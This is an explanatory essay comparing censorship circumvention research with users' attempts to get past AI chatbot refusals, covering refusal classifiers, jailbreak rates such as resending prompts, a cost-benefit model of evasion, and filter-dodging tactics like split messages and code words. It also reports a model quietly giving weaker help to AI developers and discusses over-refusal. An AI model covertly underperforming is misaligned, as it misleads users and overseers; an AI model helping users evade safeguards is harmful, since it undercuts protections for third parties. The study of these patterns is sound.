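# What censorship circumvention research predicts about user pressure on AI model refusals

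## What is being compared when a refusal is likened to censorship?

Companies that run AI chatbots set rules for what the chatbots may produce, and a chatbot usually declines a request that breaks them. Some users accept the refusal, and others try to get around it. People have long responded in the same ways to older restrictions, chiefly state blocks on websites and social media platforms' filters on posts, and researchers have studied who evades these restrictions, how, and why. Their findings yield predictions about how many chatbot users will try to evade a refusal, for what purpose, with how much skill, and whether it matters that they think the refusal is unjustified. How well these predictions hold depends on how similar chatbot refusals are to the older restrictions.

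Instagram does not load in China because the state blocks it. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, recalls overturning Meta's removal of a post over an Iranian protest slogan. The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but in common use it is closer to "down with Khamenei". ABC News reported in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) that Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against China's leader or Thailand's king.

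### How each restriction works

A state that wants to block a website usually acts on the network between the site and its users. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) summarises several ways that China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, does this. When a browser looks up a forbidden site, the firewall sends back a false address. When unencrypted traffic contains a forbidden keyword, the firewall injects a message that breaks the connection. Encryption hides a page's contents, but the browser has generally still sent the site's name in readable form, and the firewall filters on that too.

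A cruder method is to discard all traffic bound for a given numerical address. If several sites share the address, they all become unreachable, which *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) calls overblocking. Some censors show a notice, while others produce a misleading error so that the user never learns of the block. Much of this blocking can be evaded. Wendzel and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 70 countries in which censors still relied on filters that are easy to bypass. Such filters add friction, meaning that blocked material takes more time, money and trouble to reach but remains accessible.

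A platform has an easier job, since the posts sit on its own servers. The simplest filter is a list of words. On the Chinese messaging app WeChat, images and combinations of words can also trigger filtering. Bigger operations add human reviewers and classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to estimate whether a post breaks a rule. Word lists handle context poorly. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, note that keyword filters have misclassified activists' calls to action, and that users respond with inventive spellings and code words, known as algospeak.

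Part of the restriction on a chatbot lies in the large language model, the program behind it. Developers first train the model on a vast quantity of text, then train it further towards the answers they prefer, some of which are refusals. OpenAI writes in its safety documentation for GPT-5 that this training traditionally aimed at either full help or flat refusal, and that the result was brittle where a user's purpose was unclear. With GPT-5, the company moved towards "safe completions", which can answer in general terms where the details might do harm. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) makes this point when it separates refusals that the model generates from fixed messages and errors that a filter puts in their place.

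The other part is those filters, which are separate classifiers that read what goes into the model and what comes out. Companies add them because training alone is unreliable. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5; in Anthropic's own apps an older model answered instead, while software developers who called Fable 5 directly got an outright refusal.

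Ablove and colleagues studied the same kind of system from outside in March 2025, by recording the traffic between five Chinese chatbot services and a test computer. They found filters on the question, on the results of the chatbot's web search, and on the answer. The question filters nearly always stopped the same queries in all five runs. The answer filters were less consistent. They stopped 349 queries at least once, but only 29 of those in all five runs. When asked who leads China, Qwen sent the whole answer to the user's machine and then displayed an error in its place.

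Some enforcement also affects a user's later requests. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI told users that a high volume of risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology could lead to extra checks on their requests about any subject. The checks were temporary, though new flagged activity could prolong them.

### What the terms cover

A refusal here means that a model, or the system around it, declines a user's request because of a rule. A chatbot that declines because it lacks the knowledge or tools is not refusing in this sense, even if it uses the same words. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two by the reason given, and divide rule-based refusals into those that cite the provider's policy and those that call the request wrong. They gave each of 16 models 200 harmful prompts and found that most of the models favoured the second kind, which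 blames the user.

Refusals made under a rule should be distinguished from admissions that a system cannot answer, because people dislike both. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 participants rate correct answers, confident false ones and admissions that the system could not answer. Participants were least satisfied with the admissions, even compared with false answers that they rated as less accurate. An explanation helped when these admissions were rare but made no difference when they were frequent. So some of the irritation after any refusal comes from not getting an answer, rather than from resentment of a rule.

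Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the provider's own rules would allow. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a common example, in which a programmer asks how to "kill a python process", meaning to stop a running program, and the model refuses as if the programmer were planning violence. Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for Fable 5 on ordinary subjects under its usage policy. The rate was higher in biology by design, as discussed below.

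A jailbreak is any attempt by a user to obtain output that a model has refused or would refuse. This is broader than security researchers' usual sense because it includes simply sending the same request again. The definition includes "would refuse" because many users expect a refusal and plan for it. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of people writing stories with chatbots, 83% of first jailbreak prompts came at the start of a line of story-writing, before the model had refused anything in it.

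Circumvention is the corresponding word for states and platforms: reaching or saying what they have blocked, by technical or linguistic means.

"Censorship" here means restriction by a state, but others use the word more broadly. Wendzel and colleagues count companies among the possible censors. Yadav and colleagues apply the word to model refusals that suppress politically sensitive content. Their test reduces a political prompt to the question of whether the model can answer questions about the topic at all, and counts a refusal to answer that as censorship. Whether a company's refusals are censorship is disputed. The Oversight Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy" when a model applies one country's speech restrictions to users in another. But the International Center for Law & Economics argues that the American constitution protects a company's editorial judgment about what its AI produces,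 and TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, regards most chatbot output as non-commercial speech, whose accuracy the US Federal Trade Commission has never policed. On this view, censorship would come from a government that dictates the answers.

### Three kinds of refusal

A dangerous-capability refusal withholds practical help with serious harm, such as weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give a malicious user abilities not available elsewhere, and that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Anthropic knew the block would also turn away harmless questions, and accepted this so that it could release the model early. On 7 August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which in its own tests cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about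 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results then mostly went through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still did not.

Political refusals concern criticism of governments and leaders, protest, and disputed history. The Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems attacking various authorities. The models refused 34% of such requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% about countries that permit it, although every request came from an internet address in Australia. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, asked for a flyer against the king of Thailand, cited the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Chinese models have their own forbidden subjects. The reasons models give are a poor guide to the cause of a refusal, so it is safer to sort refusals by subject than by stated reason. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named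 leaders and then produced the flyer about Trump.

Models also refuse some requests for sexual or violent fiction. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* reports that an automatic detector found refusals for about 23% of explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the rest, so refusals are routine only for writers of explicit stories.

Refusals of political and fictional requests are often contested, meaning that a large part of the public thinks the request acceptable. There are exceptions, since few people would defend sexual stories about children or a political flyer that calls for a killing. Refusals to help with dangerous capabilities have broader support in principle, but a nurse whose question about a blood test triggered the early Fable 5 classifier also had a fair grievance.

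### What a refused user can do

The user can accept the refusal, complain, evade it or leave. A user who accepts may take the weaker model's answer or, as OpenAI advises, narrow the request to what the rules allow. A user who complains can press a thumbs-down button, for example, or apply for "trusted access", under which approved professionals meet fewer blocks.

Public complaint can also work fast. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page safety document that the model would quietly give weaker help to people building advanced AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from researchers and developers within hours of the release. Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly pass flagged requests to another model. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wished the company had dropped the restriction altogether.

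Evasion can be as simple as resending the same prompt. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 17% of prompts that followed a refusal on a sensitive subject were resends of the same text, compared with 8% after an answer. People also resend prompts for other reasons, so the difference between the two figures is a better measure of persistence. For the average user, resending got past the refusal about 36% of the time. Exit means moving to another service or to an uncensored model, which people can download and which seldom refuses anything.

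### Where the comparison gives way

Circumvention research assumes that the blocked material already exists. The standard definition, which Wendzel and colleagues adopt from earlier work, describes circumvention as reaching the unmodified "target" or an equivalent copy. A blocked newspaper article sits on a server, and anyone who gets around the block reads what everyone else reads. A chatbot creates its answer on request, so there is no original to check it against. Someone who jailbreaks a model for technical instructions may get wrong ones and not know it. With fiction, the user can see at once whether the story is the one they wanted, and for this reason alone jailbreaking should be more useful for stories than for chemistry.

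The conversation with a model is also private. A disguised post on a social network must get past the filter and still make sense to its readers, but a jailbreak needs no human audience, so its wording can be ugly or strange. Private conversations can still be recorded. Anthropic, for example, made 30-day retention of prompts and answers a condition of using Fable 5.

People under a censoring state may keep quiet for fear of punishment or retaliation, and Wendzel and colleagues treat this self-censorship as itself a form of censorship. But penalties for trying to get around an AI model's refusal are usually mild. OpenAI's notices do not by themselves mean that the user has broken a rule, and the extra checks mostly cause delays. With so little at risk, many people with no particular skill or cause will probably make casual attempts.

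Users can easily switch between AI services, which differ in what they refuse. Ablove and colleagues found that Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of 240 politically sensitive queries at least once, while Doubao blocked 14 of the same queries. Users who can switch so easily have less reason to learn evasion, so counts of jailbreaks will understate how many people a refusal annoyed. But switching helps only if a rival offers the same ability. If Anthropic was right that Fable 5 could give abilities found nowhere else, then would-be weapon-makers had no equal alternative at that time, and this small group would have focused on getting past the refusal itself.

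A single provider can tighten or loosen what its model refuses for all users overnight, without announcing it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on OpenAI and DeepSeek models every two weeks, using encyclopedia text on 421 social issues. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, but GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI announced neither change. States can also act suddenly, but a foreign site that a state blocks keeps running for anyone who can still reach it. When a company changes its model, users may have no older version to go back to.

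Finally, some refusals protect third parties. Getting past a biology classifier for help with a pathogen puts strangers in danger, while most of the risk of getting around a newspaper block falls on the person who does it. Governments also say that their blocks protect the public, so this claim alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from censorship. Users have to decide whether they believe it, and those who do may not want to get past the refusal.

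## When do people take the trouble to get around a block?

Most people who encounter a block don't try to get around it. China's Great Firewall blocks Google, YouTube, Facebook and many foreign newspapers. Anyone can get around it with a virtual private network, or VPN, which sends a user's traffic through a computer abroad. Yet only 3 to 5% of urban residents used one, according to surveys cited by the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) in her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. About as many Twitter users gave a location in mainland China as in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, although the mainland had roughly 100 times as many people online.

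### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts sorts methods of censorship into fear, friction and flooding, based on how they affect people. Fear covers the laws, threats and punishments that make people censor themselves. The Chinese government uses it mainly on people with an audience, such as journalists, activists and entertainers. Ordinary users seldom face punishment for what they read or write. Friction, which Roberts likens to a tax on information, holds them back instead. Flooding makes distractions plentiful. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that government workers in China write about 448 million distracting social media posts a year, concentrated around crises.

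A determined person can always get past friction, and in her book *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that this suits the government. The internet offers far more than anyone has time to read, so a small inconvenience sends most people to something else. Some of her evidence comes from weekends, when fewer moderators are at work. Posts written on a Friday tend to stay up longer, and people discuss sensitive events for longer when the events fall on a weekend. Friction is also easy to miss, whereas people who encounter an open ban learn that there is something to look for. In one of her experiments, people who ran into a block page while trying to read an article were more likely to keep looking for material on its topic.

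A 2015 survey of urban residents, which Roberts analyses in the book, shows that few people had got around the firewall, even among those who knew it was possible. About 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of those users knew that the firewall existed and that there were ways round it. Only 5% of the whole sample had ever used one, or roughly one in six of those who knew. The others who knew mostly said that they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much bother. Very few said they were afraid, though people may be slow to admit fear to an interviewer. Those who had got around the firewall were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than the rest.

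Two features of chatbot refusals should push the rate of evasion above China's 5%. Users usually see a refusal, while about half of China's internet users did not know the firewall existed. Rewording a request also takes only seconds, whereas people have to find, install and often pay for a VPN. Still, neither feature makes people want the refused answer, and lack of interest seems to stop more people than the effort or expense does.

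### What happens when evasion is free

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what students would do when getting around China's firewall was free and easy. In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used a tool to get around the firewall. They gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools on the market, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. They also spent four months encouraging a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students to read foreign news. The tool recorded which foreign sites its users visited and for how long.

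Only 55% of the students who received the circumvention tool without encouragement activated it, despite repeated reminders. They had not simply overlooked the message, since 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service, announced in the same way, activated it within a week. Students who used the circumvention tool regularly spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, around half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on the blocked newspapers, and fewer than 5% of them visited a foreign news site more than twice a week.

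Fear does not explain this well. The students knew the tool logged their browsing, and many still used it to visit pornographic sites. Chen and Yang also tested whether students hid their political views. Among students asked directly, 69% said they did not completely trust the central government. Among others, who were asked by a method that concealed each person's answer, the share was 70%.

The encouragement began with four newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from China's, which had little effect. Students then received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer they could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Among those who had activated the tool, reading time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. Over the following year, students with both the tool and the encouragement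 read the site for 3.4 minutes a week more than students with the tool alone. They read more in weeks with more news that Chinese outlets had left out. When the free subscription ended, 23% of these students paid to renew it at a discount.

Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth to them. New knowledge spread between friends, but only a little. A student whose roommate was reading foreign news and knew about a censored event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

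The participants were students, most of them at an elite university, and those keenest to get past the firewall had already left the experiment because they had their own tools. The result therefore describes only people whom the firewall had been stopping, and for them the price of a VPN was a small part of the obstacle. If chatbot users are similar, an easy and free way around refusals will lead few people to seek things they did not already want. But demand can grow with experience, and someone who has gotten around a refusal once and received a useful answer may value the next one more.

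### The Instagram block of 2014

When a censor blocks something that people use every day, those people already want access to it. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, days after large protests began in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) traces what Instagram's Chinese users did next.

They began with 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October 2014 tagged with a location in mainland China. Because the block was complete, anyone who posted from the mainland afterwards must have been evading it. They added daily rankings of iPhone apps in China, 2.3 million Twitter posts tagged to the mainland and 1.8 million tagged to Hong Kong. They also counted visits to Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked.

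The main difficulty for the study was that the protests might have sent people to Twitter for news even if China had not blocked Instagram. But the protests started on 26 September, and mainland sign-ups to Twitter did not jump until the 29th, the day of the block. There was also no similar jump in Hong Kong, where the protests were taking place and Instagram still worked.

After the block, the average number of mainland Instagram users in the sample fell from 6,368 a day to 3,376. That was still 53% of the earlier number, in a country where surveys found that about one in twenty urban residents used a VPN. Those who kept using Instagram had been receiving more likes and comments than those who stopped, which suggests that habit and attachment kept them there. Many had to find a VPN first. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September to the sixth most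 downloaded a day later.

Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram, based on guesses about how many users post on a given day and how many tag their location. People who tag their location may also be keener on Instagram than most users, in which case 53% overstates the share of all users who kept using it. The jump in VPN downloads does not depend on these assumptions.

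With a VPN, the same people could open every other site that the firewall blocked. On the day of the block, the number of new Twitter accounts created in mainland China jumped by more than 600%. The newcomers differed from the existing mainland users, many of whom were foreigners or had strong links abroad. About 80% of the newcomers had set Twitter to Chinese, compared with 39% of the existing users, and fewer of them lived in Beijing or Shanghai. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed were in entertainment, the arts or sport.

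The newcomers' interests then widened. Only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for established users, but by the newcomers' second day the two groups were similar. Blocked Wikipedia pages received about 160,000 extra views on the day of the block. Some of the largest increases were on pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and past and present Chinese leaders, which people who had owned a VPN for years would probably have read already. The Wikipedia figures include views from Chinese speakers outside China, so they are weaker evidence than the tagged posts.

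Hobbs and Roberts use the term "gateway effect" for what happens when people adopt an evasion tool to keep one thing and gain access to others. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people want to see it. Instagram lost users in China, so the block had not made it more attractive. The gateway effect requires only a habit and a tool that unblocks more than one thing, not anger or political interest.

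Some of the effect lasted. In 2017 the researchers looked at who was tweeting about the death of Liu Xiaobo, a jailed Chinese dissident and Nobel laureate. About three times as many of these users had joined Twitter in the week after the Instagram block as normal sign-up rates would predict. This was because so many people joined that week, around six times the normal number. A typical user who joined then was about half as likely as other new users to tweet about Liu's death.

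Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects when a block is sudden, people have no good replacement, and evasion is unlikely to be punished. The Chinese government may have avoided these effects with Google by slowing its services for several years before cutting them off completely in 2014, which gave users time to leave gradually.

Chatbot refusals often meet the condition about punishment. Whether they can produce a gateway effect depends on how users evade them. A phrasing that gets a model to write a love scene may not work for anything else, so a user who learns it may gain access to very little else. A universal jailbreak or an uncensored model is much more like a VPN, because a user who has it can get many kinds of refused material.

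### A pandemic, a chatbot ban and age checks

People also start to get around an unchanged block when they come to want more of what it hides. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) covers the weeks after the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January 2020. The number of people tweeting in Chinese from mainland locations rose by up to 40%, then settled about 10% above its old level. By the researchers' rough estimate, 320,000 new users joined. Mainland users also began to follow foreign news agencies, citizen journalists and activists at a faster rate than users in Hong Kong did, but there was no such difference for entertainers. A year later, nearly nine in ten of these new followers were still following.

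The newcomers read about more than the virus. During the lockdown, views of pages on China's past leaders rose by 42% relative to the rest of Chinese Wikipedia. Chang and colleagues checked other languages to see whether lockdowns generally make people read more history. Relative views of pages on past leaders fell in Persian and Russian but rose by about 20% in German and Italian, so part of the Chinese rise may come from boredom and worry, which have nothing to do with censorship.

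The case closest to chatbots comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023. The service returned at the end of the month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italy with an estimate, built from other EU countries, of what would have happened without the ban. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the estimate on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and averaged 21 points above it over the whole working week. Use of the unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, rose by about 9%, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

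A search for a VPN shows interest, but the searcher may never install one. In a later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky call their evidence of circumvention tentative. There is some evidence that many Italians went without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined programmers' activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and found that output in Italy fell by about 6% during the ban. The fall was much the same in the first week alone. If VPNs had steadily restored access, the loss should have shrunk over time. But the two teams disagree about how the ban affected programmers' output. *Beyond Code* found a 15% fall among novices, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers got more done in the first days without ChatGPT.

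The two papers also disagree about whether Italians had alternatives to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible. According to *Beyond Code*, Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023 and Claude not until May 2024. If so, users in Italy suddenly lost a tool they used habitually and had few replacements, which is when Hobbs and Roberts would expect people to look for a way around a block. The ban also took away far more than an ordinary refusal does, because it blocked everything ChatGPT did. The surge in searches is therefore a poor guide to how people react when a chatbot declines a single request.

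When a law requires pornographic sites to check ages, people who do not want to prove theirs can use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere, or visit a site that ignores the law. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg et al., 2025) compared Google searches in American states that had such laws with searches in states that did not. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site to comply, had fallen by 51%. Searches for VPNs had risen by 24%, and searches for XVideos, a big rival that had not complied, by 48%. These percentages start from different levels, so they do not show which route more people took, but a count of VPN users alone would clearly have missed a good deal of the response.

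In Britain, where age checks began on 25 July 2025, the VPN company Proton reported that hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. The regulator, Ofcom, later reported that daily VPN use had roughly doubled by mid-August and then partly fallen back. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since 10 December 2025. The law puts the duty on the platforms and sets no penalty for children. By mid-January 2026, according to Australia's online safety regulator, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, though one child may have had several of these or opened another since. Children there can get around the ban without a VPN by giving a false age or borrowing an older sibling's login, so VPN figures would be an especially bad measure of evasion.

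### A simple model of the choice

A single rule can describe the choice that people face in all these cases. A user evades a block when

p × V > E + F + M

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the attempt will succeed. V is how much more the user values the blocked content than the best alternative available without evasion. E is the effort. F is the expected penalty, the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. M is moral reluctance, the discomfort of doing something the user thinks is wrong. V, E, F and M need a common unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

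Chen and Yang reduced E almost to zero, and most students still ignored the foreign news, so V must have been small for them until the quizzes raised it. For devoted Instagram users, V was high from the start, and the pandemic raised it for people who wanted news. The gateway effect arises because E combines the one-off effort of finding and installing a VPN, K, with a small effort, e, each time someone uses it. Someone who expects to use a VPN n times faces an effort of K/n + e per use. Once they have installed one for Instagram, using it to read Wikipedia takes only e.

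The rule also shows why the number of evasions is a bad guide to the harm they do. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that in one month a million people want a mildly explicit love scene that a chatbot refuses to write, and a thousand want help with a weapon. Within each group, V is spread evenly between zero and a maximum of 10 minutes for the scene and 1,000 minutes for the weapon. A person will try to get around the refusal if V is greater than (E + F + M) / p.

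| Invented figures | Love scene | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| People who want it | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Highest value to anyone (minutes) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success, p | 50% | 5% |
| Effort, E (minutes) | 3 | 30 |
| Expected penalty, F (minutes) | 0 | 5 |
| Moral reluctance, M (minutes) | 1 | 5 |
| Value above which a person tries (minutes) | 8 | 800 |
| People who try | 200,000 | 200 |
| People who succeed | 100,000 | 10 |
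| Harm per success (arbitrary units) | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Total harm | 100 | 10,000 |

One in five people in each group tries to get around the refusal. The love scene accounts for a thousand times as many attempts as the weapon, but the weapon accounts for a hundred times as much harm. A company that judged its refusals by how many people try to get around them would spend its time on the love scene.

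Friction also affects the two groups differently. If the company makes every attempt take half a minute longer, the number of people who try for the love scene falls from 200,000 to 100,000, but the number who try for the weapon falls only from 200 to 190, because half a minute matters little to someone prepared to spend hours. To reduce the harm, the company has to lower the chance of success. If it cuts that chance for the weapon from 5% to 4.5%, about 111 people try and about five succeed, which halves the total harm.

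The exact size of these changes depends on the assumption that values are evenly spread, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The rule also oversimplifies how people behave. People misjudge their chances, and after a failure they often try again with a slightly better idea of what might work. Some may enjoy getting around a restriction they resent, so they might try even when they hardly want the content.

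### Three predictions for refusals

**Most attempts to get past refusals should concern things that many people want for ordinary reasons, and most should use methods that take almost no effort, such as rewording the request.** The students in Chen and Yang's study used their free tool mainly for search, video and social media, and there is no obvious reason to expect chatbot users to have more serious or more harmful aims. Conversation logs could show this prediction to be wrong if attempts cluster around weapons and cyberattacks, or if the typical user needs a lot of skill.

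**Sudden withdrawal recruits new evaders.** When a company abruptly removes something that people use daily, some who have never tried to get past a refusal are likely to start. Most of them will probably want it back without objecting to the company's rules more generally. Fewer should start if the company withdraws it gradually or offers something similar in its place. Those who do start will probably move on to other refused material only if the method they have learned works on it. The evidence for this prediction is weaker than for the one about volume, because it comes largely from Instagram and from a month in Italy for which there is little evidence of actual evasion.

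**Good substitutes reduce evasion.** If a rival chatbot will answer, or the same service offers a weaker model that does nearly as well, V is small and fewer people should try a jailbreak. Roberts gives the same reason for the low use of VPNs in China, where domestic sites are good enough for most purposes. But a fall in jailbreaks would not prove that fewer people were getting the refused material. An American who switches from Pornhub to XVideos avoids the age check without circumventing anything. A chatbot user who moves to an uncensored model likewise disappears from the first company's records, so a fair test has to count the people who leave as well as those who stay and try to jailbreak the model. The prediction does not apply where no rival can match the refusing model.

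## How do users disguise forbidden subjects from a filter?

A VPN doesn't stop a platform from deleting a user's post, so people who want to discuss a forbidden subject there use algospeak. Of the older practices, algospeak looks the most similar to jailbreaking, because in both cases people choose words to get past an automatic check.

### How an evasion vocabulary develops

Chinese internet filters blocked the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, 4 June 1989, so some users wrote "May 35th" instead. Because May has 31 days, a 35th would fall on 4 June. Anyone who knew the history could work this out, but a filter set to match the usual date would miss it. Once enough people use such a term, the censor notices and blocks it too. Users then need another variant, and because the obvious ones are already blocked, each new variant tends to be further from the original and harder for newcomers to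 understand.

Most disguises stay close to the original word. *MTTM* (2023), a study that tested moderation software, sorted real users' disguised toxic posts into 11 types of alteration. Replacing a word with one that sounds similar made up 36.4% of the cases, abbreviation 15.7% and switching language 14.9%. Burying the message in innocent text made up only 2.5%. Chinese social media users surveyed for *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) rated satire, acronyms and sound-alikes as the most effective disguises. Unlike the other two, satire need not alter any particular word, so the censor has nothing to add to a list of banned words.

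### Eating-disorder communities on Instagram and Tumblr

Some online communities present eating disorders as a way of life rather than an illness. In 2012, after critical press coverage, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced measures against these communities. Instagram stopped showing results for certain hashtags, the labels users attach to posts so that people can find them, and showed warnings before results for other hashtags.

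In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) searched 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 for altered spellings of tags that Instagram had restricted. Users had invented many, and these became more complex over time, as one would expect if each new variant risked being restricted in turn. Participation and support were 15 to 30% higher in the groups that used the variants. Their posts were also more toxic and referred more to self-harm.

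People had to learn the new spellings after the tags were restricted, and the least committed probably didn't bother. Those who remained would look more active and more extreme even if nobody had changed, so the restriction may not have made these communities worse. Similarly, the more popular users tended to stay on Instagram after China blocked it. Whatever the cause, the restriction left some of the most vulnerable users in contact with each other.

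Moderators can search for altered tags too. In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for users who could be found without tags, and collected 1,612 posts from public Instagram accounts and 1,000 from Tumblr blogs. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts, about 30%, had a hashtag. Users identified themselves in their profiles, through details that other members would recognise but that a hurried moderator might take for ordinary dieting. Some added that they were not promoting anything, which Gerrard reads partly as a message to moderators. Others named a backup account in case the platform closed their main one.

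The platforms also helped members find each other. Gerrard set up new accounts that posted nothing and followed no one. After Gerrard browsed and saved some of this material, the platforms' recommendation systems began to suggest more of it, and Pinterest emailed such suggestions almost daily. People already in the community could therefore see new posts without searching, so blocking searches made little difference to them.

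We cannot tell from Gerrard's 30% whether moderation drove people away from tags, because there is no figure from before 2012 or for ordinary users to compare it with. Gerrard also found the Instagram accounts by searching for openly pro-eating-disorder terms in usernames and profiles, where Instagram did not block them, so some of these users had not disguised their vocabulary.

### Guessing at the rules

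Users can tell that Instagram has restricted a tag because a search for it returns nothing or a warning. Other restrictions are harder to see. A video platform may show a video to fewer people without telling its creator, who can only guess whether a word caused the restriction.

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese videos that retell the plots of films. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with far more followers. The narrators spoke normally, but some captions replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters that spelled out or abbreviated their sound. Zhao used a language model to find likely cases, checked them by hand, and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

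About 80% of the channels altered words at some point, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Even words about killing, which were altered most often, were disguised only 5.5% of the time. These figures are minimums, because Zhao did not count other kinds of disguise, such as emoji or code words.

Many of the altered words were harmless. Creators disguised superlatives such as "most" and "first" more than 10,000 times. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims about products, and platforms enforce this against merchants, but film summaries are not advertisements. Names of political leaders hardly appeared in the dictionary. Zhao suspects that creators avoid such subjects altogether because the penalties could be severe. If so, a lack of disguised words on a subject may mean that people are too afraid to raise it.

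To estimate what creators believed about the rules, Zhao ran a sample of the captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial tools that creators use to check text before posting. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and raised about 4,000 flags on words that creators had left alone. Creators kept altering their captions even though a vice-president of Douyin has said that the restrictions apply only to online selling and that lists of supposedly sensitive words are mostly rumour.

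Being paid to advertise seems to have made creators more selective about what they altered. In videos with a built-in paid advertisement, the overall alteration rate was about 1.3 percentage points lower, other things being equal. But creators altered superlatives, which the law restricts in advertising, 3.0% of the time in these videos, compared with 2.2% in videos without such advertisements that the same channels posted on the same day. Only 498 videos had built-in advertisements, so this evidence is tentative.

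Zhao concludes that what creators believe about moderation matters more than what platforms actually moderate. The evidence shows people disguising words without good reason to think it necessary. It doesn't prove the creators wrong, because Zhao had no record of what Douyin removed or showed to fewer people, and a company executive has an interest in playing down restrictions. Creators outside China also distrust moderation. In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about evading moderation they saw as unjust.

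Some disguised words are harmful. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in the text of at least 11% of potentially harmful teenage videos on the Chinese video platforms Douyin and Kwai. A disguised word is therefore poor evidence that a ban exists or that the user means harm.

### What people do after a filter stops them

Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users, replaces words that its chat filter rejects with hash signs, so players can see at once what was blocked and try again. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) recorded about 2 million public chat messages from 105,214 users in four popular games during 2024 and 2025. Roblox had masked all or part of about 4% of them. The researchers then chose 94 users who had at least seven masked messages each, and read 12,612 messages to see how these users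 adapted.

The researchers found that users adapted in six ways. Most often, they split the forbidden content across several messages, which works against a filter that checks each message separately. Users also restated the content in another form, altered the spelling, replaced letters with symbols, and used code words or abbreviations. Some tried one version after another to learn what the filter would let through. Many of the messages were abusive or sexual, and some were attempts to get personal details from other players.

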